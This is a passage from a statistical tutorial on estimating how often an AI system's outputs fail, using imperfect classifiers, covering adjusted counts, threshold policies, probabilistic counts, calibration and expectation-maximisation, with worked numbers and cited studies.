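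Repeating the measurement may not help, because a developer who estimates the rate every week will usually reuse the same validation set, and every estimate will then contain the same error in f. If that set contained 13 false flags, the estimate would stay near −677 and the developer would report zero every week. All of these zeros would come from one unlucky sample of non-failures, though they could be mistaken for confirmation. If the developer also recorded the negative estimate and its standard error, someone else could at least average that estimate with those from other validation sets.

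The interval around a clipped estimate can also be too narrow. In one of Rosin and colleagues' more complicated simulations, prevalence and both of the test's error rates were 1%. Clipping set 39% of the estimates to zero, and intervals meant to contain the true prevalence 95% of the time did so only 59% of the time.

Clipping can matter even when the published estimate is positive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* clips the corrected rate to zero when the raw rate is below 3.2%. For pairs of criticisms by two different human reviewers of the same paper, the judge classified 6.0% as similar, and the correction lowered this to 3.4%. But the estimate of f rested on three mistakes in 94 pairs, and with six mistakes the corrected figure would have been zero. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers redrew the judge's error rates 10,000 times from binomial distributions.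 About 8% of such redraws give six or more mistakes, which is enough to put the lower end of the 95% interval at 0.0%. The upper end is 7.7%. The data are therefore compatible with human reviewers almost never making the same criticism, and with their making it more often than the raw rate suggests.

This interval leaves out the uncertainty about whether the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on pairs written by humans. All 94 pairs involved at least one AI review, so the researchers had to assume that it does, an assumption they call "plausible but untested". At a raw rate of 6.0%, an f of 5% would reduce the corrected figure to about 1.2%.

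### When the classifier flags nothing

A classifier can also fail in the opposite direction, by flagging nothing. The adjusted count is then −f/(t − f), which is zero if f is zero and negative otherwise. Clipping raises negative values to zero, so the developer reports zero whatever the recall is.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case. Their system is an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and an automatic gate passes or fails each test conversation. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a batch they report separately, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems, a recall of 22% with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%.

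The gate's recall for bad answers is close to zero by design, because it fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns no response or breaks a hard-coded rule. A language-model judge also scores each conversation, but its scores do not feed into the gate. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 220. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the two results and describe a gate with a recall of about 0.2 that happened to fail no conversations. The 22% is also hard to interpret, because the round numbers of the two batches overlap, and a gate that failed none of those conversations could not have caught anything in them. The figure may be based on problems that the judge recorded elsewhere.

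When t and f are both zero, the adjusted count is 0/0 and gives no estimate. A gate that does raise flags may be no more useful. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, this gate failed 121 (32%), all because the agent had returned no response. That flag rate does not measure how often the agent's answers were wrong.

If the gate flags none of n outputs, a developer who has measured its recall, t, can still put an upper limit on the true rate. At 95% confidence, this limit is about 3/(nt). For 100 conversations, it is 14% if recall is 22% and 50% if recall is 6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone who knows only that the gate reported 0% cannot put any limit on the true rate, which is right when recall is unknown.

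They also calculate, only as an illustration, that if a gate with a recall of around 0.2 reported a failure rate of 10%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. They never measured the gate's false-positive rate, and their recall figure counts types of problem, whereas the formula needs the share of failed conversations that the gate catches. The test conversations were designed to over-represent difficult situations, and a single analyst labelled the batch with 23 defects. Failures were not rare in this system. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. The gate's zero resulted from how its developers had built it and would have been the same at any failure rate.

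Labelled failures protect against this. The 500 in the running example barely improved the precision of the estimate, but if the classifier had flagged none of them, the developer would have known that its recall was below about 0.6% and that a count of zero in deployment was no evidence that failures were rare.

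## Choosing the classifier's threshold for counting

The recall of 90% and the false-positive rate of 0.5% both depend on the developer's threshold, and a stricter threshold would lower both. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the classifier catches half of the failures and flags one non-failure in 10,000 (t = 0.50, f = 0.0001). Whether this threshold is better depends on how the flags will be used.

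Suppose the developer wants to catch failures and considers one missed failure as bad as 100 false alarms. Over the million outputs, the original threshold misses 100 failures and raises 4,995 false alarms, which is equivalent to 14,995 false alarms in total. The strict threshold misses 500 failures and raises about 100 false alarms, which is equivalent to about 50,100. The original threshold is therefore much better for catching failures.

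Misses matter much less for counting, because dividing by t − f in the adjusted count makes up for them on average. The threshold matters mainly through how much the adjusted count would vary from one validation set to another. Accuracy is no guide to this variation, since flagging nothing would produce fewer errors than the original threshold does.

### Forman's threshold policies

Ordinary training and tuning can produce a threshold that is too strict even for counting. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann and Klar, 2024) shows that as a class becomes rarer, the recall of the classifier with the best possible F-measure falls to zero. Brank, Milić-Frayling and colleagues (2003) found that when positive examples were scarce, support vector machines, a standard kind of text classifier, still scored documents sensibly but set the threshold too high.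 The patent *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class* (Forman and Suermondt, 2009) describes an extreme case in which about 2% of the training examples are positive and the default threshold flags nothing, so the adjusted count gives no estimate.

Forman's solution, which he published in 2006 and 2008, was to keep the classifier and move the threshold. The developer scores the labelled examples by cross-validation, works out t and f at every possible threshold, and picks one by a fixed rule:

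- MAX picks the threshold with the largest t − f.
- X picks the threshold at which f equals 1 − t, so that the share of non-failures wrongly flagged equals the share of failures missed.
- T50 picks the threshold at which t is 0.5.

The developer then counts the deployment flags at that threshold and applies the adjusted count with the matching t and f.

MAX is meant to keep the formula's denominator large, and X and T50 to avoid the extremes of the score range. Esuli and colleagues quote Forman's aim of admitting "many more false positives", which would give "worse classifier accuracy but better quantifier accuracy".

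Median Sweep, his fourth method, computes the adjusted count at many thresholds and takes the median, which outliers barely affect. A common variant first discards every threshold at which t − f is 0.25 or less.

Forman tested his methods on classes as rare as 1% of cases and reported that some gave reliable estimates even at 1%, which is ten times the prevalence in the running example. Esuli and colleagues also object that the three single-threshold rules do not make the measured t and f more accurate for the new data, and that there is no particular reason to expect the median of many estimates to be close to the truth.

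### The best threshold when failures are very rare

As p approaches zero, the variance formula reduces to

Var(p̂) ≈ [ f(1 − f) / (t − f)² ] × (1/N + 1/n₀)

where N is the number of deployed outputs and n₀ the number of labelled non-failures. Only the part in square brackets depends on the threshold, so the best threshold for counting very rare failures is the one that makes it smallest. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, proposed a policy that comes to the same thing at low prevalence. It picks the threshold that minimises the variance of a flag divided by (t − f)².

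The bracketed term is 0.0062 at the original threshold and 0.0004 at the strict one. The strict threshold therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about 15, and the standard error falls from about 1,760 failures per million to about 450.

To see where Forman's rules would put the threshold, we need t and f at every possible threshold. We assume that scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for non-failures, and mean 3.72 and standard deviation 0.89 for failures. These values reproduce both the original threshold and the strict one, which is also the T50 threshold.

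| Threshold | t | f | t − f | Expected false flags among 2,000 non-failures | Standard error from f (failures per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 97.7% | 2.63% | 0.951 | 53 | 3,760 |
| X | 97.5% | 2.47% | 0.951 | 49 | 3,640 |
| Original | 90% | 0.5% | 0.895 | 10 | 1,760 |
| T50 (strict) | 50% | 0.01% | 0.500 | 0.2 | 450 |

MAX, the loose threshold, has the largest denominator and the largest error. The 1,000 failures put the number of flags 500 above the expected number of false flags under T50 and 951 above it under MAX, nearly twice as many. But the error in the expected number of false flags grows from about 220 to about 3,580, a factor of 16.

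So the advice to accept many false positives in return for a larger denominator, t − f, is wrong for this developer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, MAX has about 70 times the variance of T50 in the running example. The advice suits problems in which the default threshold flags almost nothing, so that t − f is close to zero, or in which positives are common. If half of the outputs were failures, MAX would have about 1/31 of the variance of T50, because errors in t would matter most. The two have equal variance at a prevalence of just under 8%.

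The preference for loose thresholds persists in current software. Tasche notes that MAX amounts to flagging an output whenever its predicted probability of failure exceeds the share of failures in the training data. Friedman's method uses the same threshold. At low prevalence it does not minimise the variance of the estimate, although *Adjust Counting*, a guide to the mlquantify software library, recommends it on the ground that it theoretically does.

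A better threshold also cannot make up for a weak classifier, although Forman argued that good counts do not require an accurate one. In *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, Tasche (2021) derives a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, and the limit falls as the scores separate the classes better. One classifier in his simulations scores a random positive above a random negative 96% of the time. If that classifier were used with T50 and the running example's validation set, the standard error would be about 3,560 failures per million, eight times as large as in the table.

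### Combining many thresholds

The version of Median Sweep that Kloos and colleagues describe does badly in the running example because its candidate thresholds are the scores of the deployed outputs, nearly all of which are non-failures. About 750,000 of the million scores pass the test that t − f exceeds 0.25. At the median of these thresholds, the classifier would flag about 37% of all non-failures, and the adjusted count would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, 17 times the true prevalence. Taking the median of the estimates removes little of this error, because every estimate depends on the same 2,000 labelled non-failures.

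Forman and Suermondt's patent allows other choices, such as thresholds evenly spaced across the score range. It also allows the developer to discard counts below a set minimum before taking the median. If the minimum were zero, discarding the negative counts would bias the median upward, as clipping does.

Kloos and colleagues modified Median Sweep to make its bias and variance easier to analyse. Their method, Continuous Sweep, works as follows:

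1. Fit a smooth distribution, such as the normal, to the labelled scores of each class, and read t and f at every threshold from the fitted curves.
2. Find the lowest and highest thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, between which t − f stays above a cutoff.
3. Compute the adjusted count at every threshold between them, using the observed flag rate.
4. Take the mean of these counts instead of the median.

In symbols, with q, f and t now depending on the threshold θ,

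p̂ = 1/(θ₂ − θ₁) × ∫ [q(θ) − f(θ)] / [t(θ) − f(θ)] dθ

where the integral runs from θ₁ to θ₂. If the two score distributions are known exactly, the estimate is unbiased, because the adjusted count is unbiased at each threshold. Kloos and colleagues also derive its variance, and choose the cutoff that minimises it in place of Forman's fixed 0.25.

The first simulations used normally distributed scores with known distributions, in 54 combinations of sample size, prevalence and spread, each with 10,000 test sets. Continuous Sweep with the optimised cutoff had a smaller error than either version of Median Sweep in all 54. When the distributions were instead estimated from 100 or 1,000 labelled examples, it was the best of the four sweep methods in 211 of 324 combinations, and Continuous Sweep with the old cutoff was best in the other 113. On product reviews from a 2022 competition, Continuous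 Sweep's average error was 2.6 percentage points, against 2.9 for Median Sweep.

The lowest prevalence in the simulations was 30%, which is 300 times the rate in the running example. Kloos and colleagues set the prevalence to 50% when choosing the cutoff, because they had found that prevalence made little difference to the variance. That may be true at the rates they simulated, but near zero the loose thresholds become far noisier than the strict ones. Changing the cutoff cannot exclude the loose thresholds, because the range between θ₁ and θ₂ always contains the threshold at which t − f is largest, which is the one MAX would choose.

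### When the validation set contains no false flags

The strict threshold has a catch. With f at 0.0001, the developer should expect only 0.2 false flags among 2,000 labelled non-failures, so most validation sets will contain none:

| False flags among 2,000 non-failures | Chance | Estimated f | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.05% | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.10% | −800 |

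The average estimate over many validation sets is still 1,000, but four developers in five would put f at zero and get an estimate 20% too high. This error of 200 failures is small compared with the typical error of 1,763 at the original threshold, but the developer cannot see it. With f at zero, the variance formula treats the false-positive rate as known exactly and gives a standard error of only about 70 failures. The 95% interval would run from roughly 1,060 to 1,340 and miss the true value.

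The developer also cannot confirm that f is as low as 0.01%, because finding no false flags among 2,000 non-failures is compatible with an f of up to about 0.15%. If f were 0.1%, about one such validation set in seven would still contain no false flags, and the estimate would be about 3,000 failures.

Fitting distributions to the scores, as in Continuous Sweep, seems to avoid this problem because it uses all 2,000 scores to estimate how many non-failures lie above the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, the developer could estimate an f of 0.01% to within about 0.0025 percentage points, and the standard error due to uncertainty in f would fall from about 450 failures to about 50.

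But this depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, where there are almost no labelled examples to check it. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation looks similar in the middle but puts 0.12% of non-failures above the strict threshold, nearly 12 times as many as a normal distribution. A developer who assumed a normal distribution would then estimate about 3,150 failures instead of 1,000. In Kloos and colleagues' third simulation, which used skewed scores, Continuous Sweep with a normal fit beat Median Sweep when the skew was small but did worse as the skew grew.

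### Choosing the threshold and measuring its error rates on the same data

So far we have treated the strict threshold as fixed in advance. Searching for the best threshold on the validation set and then measuring t and f on the same set introduces a bias. A search for the largest t − f favours thresholds at which this sample happens to contain few false flags, so the measured f tends to be lower than the true one, and the corrected count too high. QuaPy, an open-source library of quantification methods, uses the same data for both steps in its versions of MAX and X.

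Searching for the threshold with the smallest f(1 − f)/(t − f)² is worse. At any threshold above the highest-scoring labelled non-failure, the measured f is zero, so the apparent variance is zero too. The search will always end at one of these thresholds, and the developer would naturally take the lowest, which has the highest recall. For a threshold just above the highest of 2,000 non-failure scores, the true f averages 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05%. This would produce about 500 false flags in deployment that the formula does not subtract. With a recall of around 70%, they would raise the estimate by about 700 failures.

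With a fixed threshold, some validation sets happen to contain a false flag and others contain none, so errors in the measured false positive rate f average out across sets. When the threshold is chosen to leave no false flags in the validation set, the measured f is zero every time and the error does not average out.

The developer can prevent this by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled outputs and measuring t and f on another. Splitting the validation set would leave only 1,000 non-failures for measuring f, which would raise the standard error at the strict threshold from about 450 to about 630. Choosing the threshold from cross-validated scores on the training data would leave the whole validation set for measuring t and f.

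T50 largely avoids the problem without splitting the data. It sets the threshold using only the labelled failures, so the non-failures remain a fair sample for measuring f. The measured t is 50% by construction. With 500 labelled failures, the true t typically differs from this by about 2 percentage points, which changes the estimate by only about 45 failures.

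## Adding up probabilities instead of flags

A flag discards information, because an output that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as one that the classifier is almost certain about. Many classifiers also give each output a probability of failure, and a developer can average these probabilities instead of counting flags. For N deployed outputs with probabilities s₁ to s_N, the estimate is

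p̂ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Adding up a classifier's probabilities instead of its flags is called the probabilistic count. Esuli and colleagues trace the idea to Lewis, who argued in 1995 that to estimate how many items belong to a class, one should add up their probabilities of membership rather than use them to classify each item. They credit its first use as a quantification method to *Quantification via Probability Estimators* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2010).

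The method depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the outputs to which it gives probability s, a share s really are failures. If this holds for the deployed outputs, the probabilistic count is right on average:

P(failure | s) = s

average of s = average of P(failure | s) = p

The upper line is the definition of calibration, and averaging it over all deployed outputs gives the lower line. No threshold or error rate appears in the argument.

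### Calibration after enriched training

The difficulty is that developers usually calibrate on enriched data. If π is the share of failures in a dataset, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for an output x in that dataset:

P(failure | x) = π P(x | failure) / [π P(x | failure) + (1 − π) P(x | non-failure)]

Under label shift, P(x | failure) and P(x | non-failure) stay fixed, but π falls from the enriched share to the deployment prevalence, so the correct probability for the same output also falls. Under covariate shift, it would stay the same (*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, 2025). Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) note in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* that when an input carries no information about its class, the classifier's probability is the share of positives in its training data. A classifier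 trained on equal numbers of failures and non-failures would therefore give such an input a probability of 50%, when the correct probability in deployment is 0.1%.

Suppose the running example's classifier is perfectly calibrated on a half-and-half set and gives only two probabilities, one to flagged outputs and one to the rest. For flagged outputs the probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.005) = 0.994, and for unflagged ones it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.995) = 0.091. Over the million deployed outputs, these add up as follows:

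| | Outputs | Actual failures | Probability given to each | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,895 | 900 | 0.994 | 5,862 |
| Unflagged | 994,105 | 100 | 0.091 | 90,786 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | – | 96,648 |

The probabilistic count gives a failure rate of 9.7%, about 97 times the true rate and 16 times the raw flag rate. Unflagged outputs contribute 94% of the count. Each has a probability of 0.091, low enough for a developer to ignore any one of them, but there are nearly a million. If none of the outputs were failures, the count would still be 95,840.

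In 2005, Forman rejected the probabilistic count without testing it, arguing that probabilities calibrated on the training data cannot also be calibrated on data with a different class mix. Esuli and colleagues agree with this objection. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, reached a similar conclusion about classifiers tuned to flag as many items as there are positives in the training data. Their uncorrected counts can work in principle, but only if the new data has the same or nearly the same prevalence as the training data.

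### Correcting the probabilities

If the developer knew the deployment prevalence, they could repair each probability. The correction is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of non-failure:

deployment odds = enriched odds × [p/(1 − p)] / [π/(1 − π)]

This follows from Bayes' rule, since the odds for any output are π/(1 − π) multiplied by a ratio that label shift leaves unchanged. π/(1 − π) is 1 in a half-and-half set and 1/999 in deployment, so the developer divides the odds by 999. For flagged outputs, the odds fall from 180 to 0.18, which is a probability of 0.153, the classifier's precision in deployment. For unflagged outputs, the probability falls from 0.091 to 0.0001. The corrected probabilities sum to 900 over the flagged outputs and 100 over the unflagged ones, which gives the correct total of 1,000.

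But the formula contains p, the quantity that the developer wants to estimate. If they put in a guess, the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed failures per million | Corrected probabilistic count |
|---|---|
| 100 | 114 |
| 500 | 537 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,763 |
| 10,000 | 4,811 |
| 500,000 (no correction) | 96,648 |

A developer who expected 100 failures per million would get 114 and might take this as confirmation. But each result is closer to the true rate than the guess used to produce it, so some methods repeat the correction until the estimate stops changing.

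The table also covers milder enrichment. A classifier calibrated on data with 1% failures gives the same probabilities as one corrected to an assumed failure rate of 10,000 per million, so its uncorrected count would be nearly five times too high.

### Checking very small probabilities

The calibration is hard to check directly because the probabilities that matter are too small. If the average probability for unflagged outputs were 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, the count would rise by 994 failures and roughly double. An ordinary calibration plot sorts outputs into ten equal ranges of probability and compares each range's average with its actual failure rate. Both values fall in the lowest range, where an error of 0.001 is too small to see.

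Labelling unflagged outputs from deployment is a slow way to detect the error. At a true rate of 0.0001, the developer would find, on average, one failure in every 10,000 outputs. Measuring that rate to within half its value, with 95% confidence, would take about 150,000 labels.

The classifier misses 50 of the 500 failures in the validation set, so the developer can work out how much the absence of a flag should lower the odds of failure. But to turn those odds into a probability, the developer again needs p.

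Rounding can distort the estimate as much as bad calibration does. If a language-model judge reports probabilities in whole percentages, it can give a typical unflagged output either 0% or 1%. Reporting 0% for all of them would leave the 100 missed failures out of the count, while reporting 1% would add about 9,940 to it.

### The adjusted probabilistic count

Bella and colleagues also proposed a version that doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Let m₁ be the average score of failures and m₀ the average score of non-failures, both measured on the validation set. Under label shift these averages carry over to deployment, just as t and f do, so the average score there, s̄, satisfies

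s̄ = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀

and solving for p gives the adjusted probabilistic count:

p̂ = (s̄ − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

In the example, m₁ is 0.9042, m₀ is 0.0958 and s̄ is 0.0966. The estimate is 0.00081/0.808, or 0.1%. The unflagged outputs still contribute most of s̄, but subtracting m₀ removes what they would have contributed if there were no failures.

This version assumes that scores within each class are distributed the same way in both datasets, but it does not require them to be correct probabilities. Forman's objection to the plain version therefore fails here, although he rejected this version for the same reason. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, prove that the general formula, which they call the ratio estimator, is consistent for any score whose average differs between the two classes. When the score is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, it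 reduces to the ordinary adjusted count.

Like the adjusted count, this estimate can be negative. Esuli and colleagues suggest replacing clipping with a softmax, a function that converts any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. This would greatly overestimate the rate of rare failures. Applied to the correct shares of 0.1% and 99.9%, a softmax returns 27% and 73%.

### When probabilities are more precise than flags

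Adding up probabilities is no more precise than the adjusted count if the classifier gives only two possible scores rather than graded probabilities. Each score is then a fixed number plus a multiple of the flag. The number and the multiple both cancel in the formula, so the two methods give the same estimate for every validation set.

Vaz and colleagues derive the variance for any score. When deployed outputs far outnumber labelled ones, it is approximately

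Var(p̂) ≈ [(1 − p)² v₀/n₀ + p² v₁/n₁] / (m₁ − m₀)²

where v₀ and v₁ are the variances of the score among non-failures and failures, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled examples. For flags, v₀ is f(1 − f). When failures are rare the term in p² vanishes, so the adjusted probabilistic count is more precise than the adjusted count if

v₀/(m₁ − m₀)² < f(1 − f)/(t − f)²

In other words, the scores of non-failures must vary little compared with the gap between the class averages. Under the normal score distributions used earlier to compare thresholds, the options rank as follows:

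| What the developer averages | Standard error (failures per million) |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 6,010 |
| Flags at the MAX threshold | 3,760 |
| Probabilities calibrated half-and-half | 3,260 |
| Flags at the original threshold | 1,760 |
| Flags at the T50 threshold | 450 |
| Probabilities corrected to 0.1% | 450 |

Averaging half-and-half probabilities is somewhat more precise than counting flags at the MAX threshold, where those probabilities reach 0.5. Experiments by Vaz and colleagues agree with this. Bella's version beat the adjusted count in essentially all scenarios across five datasets, each with 150 labelled examples per class, but the prevalences tested ran from 10% to 50%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, counting flags from a stricter threshold is far more precise than averaging half-and-half probabilities, because many non-failures get middling probabilities such as 0.2 or 0.4, which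 add noise to m₀.

Correcting the probabilities to 0.1% before averaging them removes most of this noise, because it pushes the scores of nearly all non-failures close to zero. The correction still requires a guess at p. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but no longer biases it, because the developer computes m₁, m₀ and s̄ from the same corrected scores.

Chow works out which score is best. In large samples it is the probability of failure corrected to a particular reference prevalence, which depends on the sample sizes as well as on p:

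γ* = [p/N + p²/n₁] / [1/N + (1 − p)²/n₀ + p²/n₁]

In the running example γ* is about six per million, far below even the true prevalence, because almost all of the error comes from the labelled non-failures. A score corrected that far would be close to zero for all but the most suspicious outputs.

With 2,000 labelled non-failures, the developer cannot rely on this large-sample result. Even with the correction to 0.1%, the precision depends on non-failures that the validation set may not contain. On average, the set would contain fewer than one non-failure with a corrected probability above 0.25. With most validation sets, the developer would therefore underestimate m₀, and the estimate would look more certain than it is, as with flags at the strict threshold.

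### Simulated calibration errors

Igiraneza and colleagues tested how bad calibration affects quantifiers. They trained a classifier on simulated data, converted each of its probabilities to log-odds, added a constant b, and converted the result back. This raises every probability without changing their ranking. They increased b from 0 to 5, which multiplies the odds by up to 148, and applied each method to 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items.

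The adjusted probabilistic count stayed accurate as b increased. Methods that depend on where scores fall between 0 and 1 became less accurate, including a version of the researchers' Bayesian method that sorts scores into fixed ranges. The adjusted count also became less accurate when b was very large. This is odd because its threshold was chosen again using the shifted scores, and the shift had not changed their ranking. Searching over too few thresholds could explain this.

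Their shift is equivalent to the prior correction, since adding b to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant. Using half-and-half probabilities without correction at a prevalence of 0.1% amounts to an error of b = 6.9, which is larger than any they simulated. An error that large makes the plain probabilistic count useless, but they did not test that method.

The stability of the adjusted version is also less reassuring for rare failures than it appears. Igiraneza and colleagues averaged their results over prevalences from 0 to 100%. About one test set in a hundred contained no positives, and the next lowest prevalence was 1%. In the running example, under the same normal score distributions, adding 5 to the log-odds of the half-and-half probabilities would leave the adjusted probabilistic count consistent but triple its standard error, from about 3,260 failures per million to about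 9,900.

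## Fitting the whole distribution of classifier scores

When a developer corrects the classifier's probabilities to a guessed prevalence, their average lies closer to the true rate than the guess did. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, turned this into an estimator by using each average as the next guess. Their procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation, a general algorithm for fitting a model when some of the data (here the labels) are missing:

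1. Start from a prevalence, usually the share of failures in the training data.
2. Correct every deployed output's probability to that prevalence.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prevalence stops changing.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) still lists this method and black-box shift estimation as the two dominant approaches.

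### How slowly it approaches a small rate

Take the running example's classifier, calibrated on a half-and-half set, with one probability for flagged outputs and another for the rest. The starting prevalence is 50%, so the first round leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives the plain probabilistic count:

| Round | Probability for flagged outputs | Probability for unflagged outputs | Estimated failures per million |
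|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.0913 | 96,648 |
| 2 | 0.951 | 0.0106 | 16,180 |
| 3 | 0.747 | 0.0017 | 6,047 |
| 4 | 0.523 | 0.0006 | 3,689 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.0004 | 2,727 |
| 10 | 0.219 | 0.0002 | 1,444 |
| 20 | 0.164 | 0.0001 | 1,077 |

The first three rounds remove most of the error, but near the end each round removes only about 14% of what remains. Later rounds remove less because flagged outputs are hard to classify at low prevalence. Their corrected probabilities depend heavily on the current estimate, so the average of these probabilities largely reproduces that estimate.

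With a calibrated classifier and plenty of deployment data, the estimate decreases toward the true failure rate. Ziegler and Czyż (2019) prove in *Unsupervised Recalibration* that if the probabilities are calibrated for a rate higher than the true one, their average is above the true rate but no higher than the calibrated rate. This holds in every round, so a developer who stops early will overestimate the failure rate.

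Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds, but their test sets contained 10% to 90% positives. In the running example, where failures are rare, five rounds give an estimate 2.7 times too high. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, stopped when the estimate changed by less than one in a million, or after 1,000 rounds. That rule would bring the estimate in the running example within 1% of the truth. A tolerance of one in 10,000 would stop the procedure too early, after 11 rounds, with an estimate of 1,362 failures. If there were no failures, convergence would be even slower, and the one-in-a-million rule would still leave an estimate of about 80 failures.

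Starting from a lower prevalence saves time and does not change the final answer. The procedure looks for the p that maximises the log-likelihood of the deployed outputs, which is, up to a constant,

Σ log[ p sᵢ/π + (1 − p)(1 − sᵢ)/(1 − π) ]

where sᵢ is the original probability for output i and π is the share of failures in the data used for calibration. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that the function is concave, so any peak is the highest one. The developer could therefore start at 1%, or use a faster optimiser. Starting at exactly zero fails, because every corrected probability is then zero and stays there.

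With only two possible scores, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the adjusted count, or zero if that count is negative. Expectation-maximisation therefore has the same sampling error as the clipped adjusted count, including the 30% chance that the estimate is zero.

### The calibration it needs

The likelihood formula doesn't include the false-positive rate, but the calibrated probabilities depend on it. In the half-and-half set, an error of less than half a percentage point in the probability for a flagged output can reduce the estimate to zero or more than triple it. The correct probability is 0.9945. If the classifier gave 0.990 instead, the procedure would converge on zero failures, and if it gave 0.997, the estimate would be about 3,550.

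Alexandari and colleagues studied how to calibrate neural networks for this purpose. A network computes a raw number for each class and converts these numbers to probabilities. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides the raw numbers by a constant fitted on held-out data, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme. It can leave the average probability of a class too high or too low, so bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a fitted constant for each class. With two classes, this is equivalent to Platt scaling, a much older method that fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds.

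They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 8,000 validation images, 8,000 test images and severe changes in the class mix. Without calibration, expectation-maximisation had about nine times the squared error of black-box shift estimation using probabilities. Temperature scaling barely helped. With the added constants, expectation-maximisation's error fell to about a fifth of the other method's.

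If the calibrated probabilities are still slightly biased, π should be their average over the validation set, so that the same bias appears in both. Otherwise the procedure will estimate a shift even when none has occurred. Temperature scaling left such a bias on photographs of eyes graded for diabetic damage. Adapting the classifier to a test set with 50% healthy eyes reduced its accuracy by 64.5 percentage points when Alexandari and colleagues set π to the labelled share, but raised it by 2.2 points when they used the average probability. They suspect that the danger is greatest when π is small, because the formula divides by it. Enriched validation data help because a small error matters much less when π is 20% than when it is 0.1%.

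Two sets of experiments support the need for calibration in the two-class case. In the experiments with the one-in-a-million stopping rule, Esuli and colleagues classified Reuters news stories, training and testing each type of classifier 18,500 times. Compared with classify-and-count, expectation-maximisation reduced the error in estimated prevalence by 43.5% on average for calibrated classifiers but increased it by 72.7% for uncalibrated ones.

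Saerens and colleagues found that errors in the probabilities pulled estimates toward the class proportions in the training data. They trained a network on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes. On test sets with 10% positives, the average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the adjusted count. The comparison is biased against the adjusted count because they measured its error rates on the training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data.

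### Why graded scores are more informative

In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain when maximum likelihood beats black-box shift estimation. They prove that maximum likelihood is consistent if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. They also show that a confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration that gives every output with the same predicted class the same probability.

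To find out whether the crude probabilities or the fitting method caused the difference, they ran maximum likelihood on the crude probabilities. Its error was about the same as that of black-box shift estimation. With finer probabilities, its squared error was 2 to 10 times smaller. In a simulation where they knew the exact probabilities, they sorted the probabilities into bins and replaced each one with its bin's average. The error fell as they used more bins.

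For the running example, we can use the normal score distributions from earlier to calculate how much using the full scores could reduce the error. If the developer knew both distributions exactly, the only error would come from deployment sampling. The standard error would be 86 failures per million with flags at the original threshold, 49 with flags at the T50 threshold, and 44 with every score. Using the full scores is only slightly better than using one well-chosen threshold, and all three errors are small compared with the error of 1,760 failures per million that comes from uncertainty in f at the original threshold.

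Graded scores make the estimate less sensitive to some calibration errors. If the classifier overstated every output's odds of failure by 10%, the estimate would rise by about 58% with two scores but only about 9% with the full normal scores. A mistake about the shape of the upper tail causes a larger error. Suppose non-failures' scores follow a logistic distribution and the developer fits a normal one with the same mean and standard deviation. Maximum likelihood would then estimate about 4,200 failures instead of 1,000, while the same mistake at the T50 threshold would give an estimate of 3,150.

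Garg and colleagues also work out how miscalibration affects the estimate for a classifier with two scores, trained on classes of equal size. The error in the estimate is proportional to the calibration error times the size of the shift. A shift from 50% to 0.1% is nearly the largest possible, so miscalibration has almost its greatest effect.

### The most efficient estimator in theory

Maximum likelihood takes the calibrated probabilities as given, so it does not allow for errors in the labelled data used to calibrate them. Chow proposes a method called SELSE that accounts for both the labelled and unlabelled samples and assumes no particular shape for the score distributions. He proves that it is semiparametrically efficient, which means that in large samples it has the smallest variance in a broad family of estimators. The family includes the adjusted count, the adjusted probabilistic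 count and expectation-maximisation. In his experiments, the improvement was especially large when unlabelled items far outnumbered labelled ones, as they do for our developer.

SELSE uses the score described earlier, corrected to about six failures per million. Under the normal score distributions, its large-sample standard error is about 190 failures per million, compared with 450 for T50.

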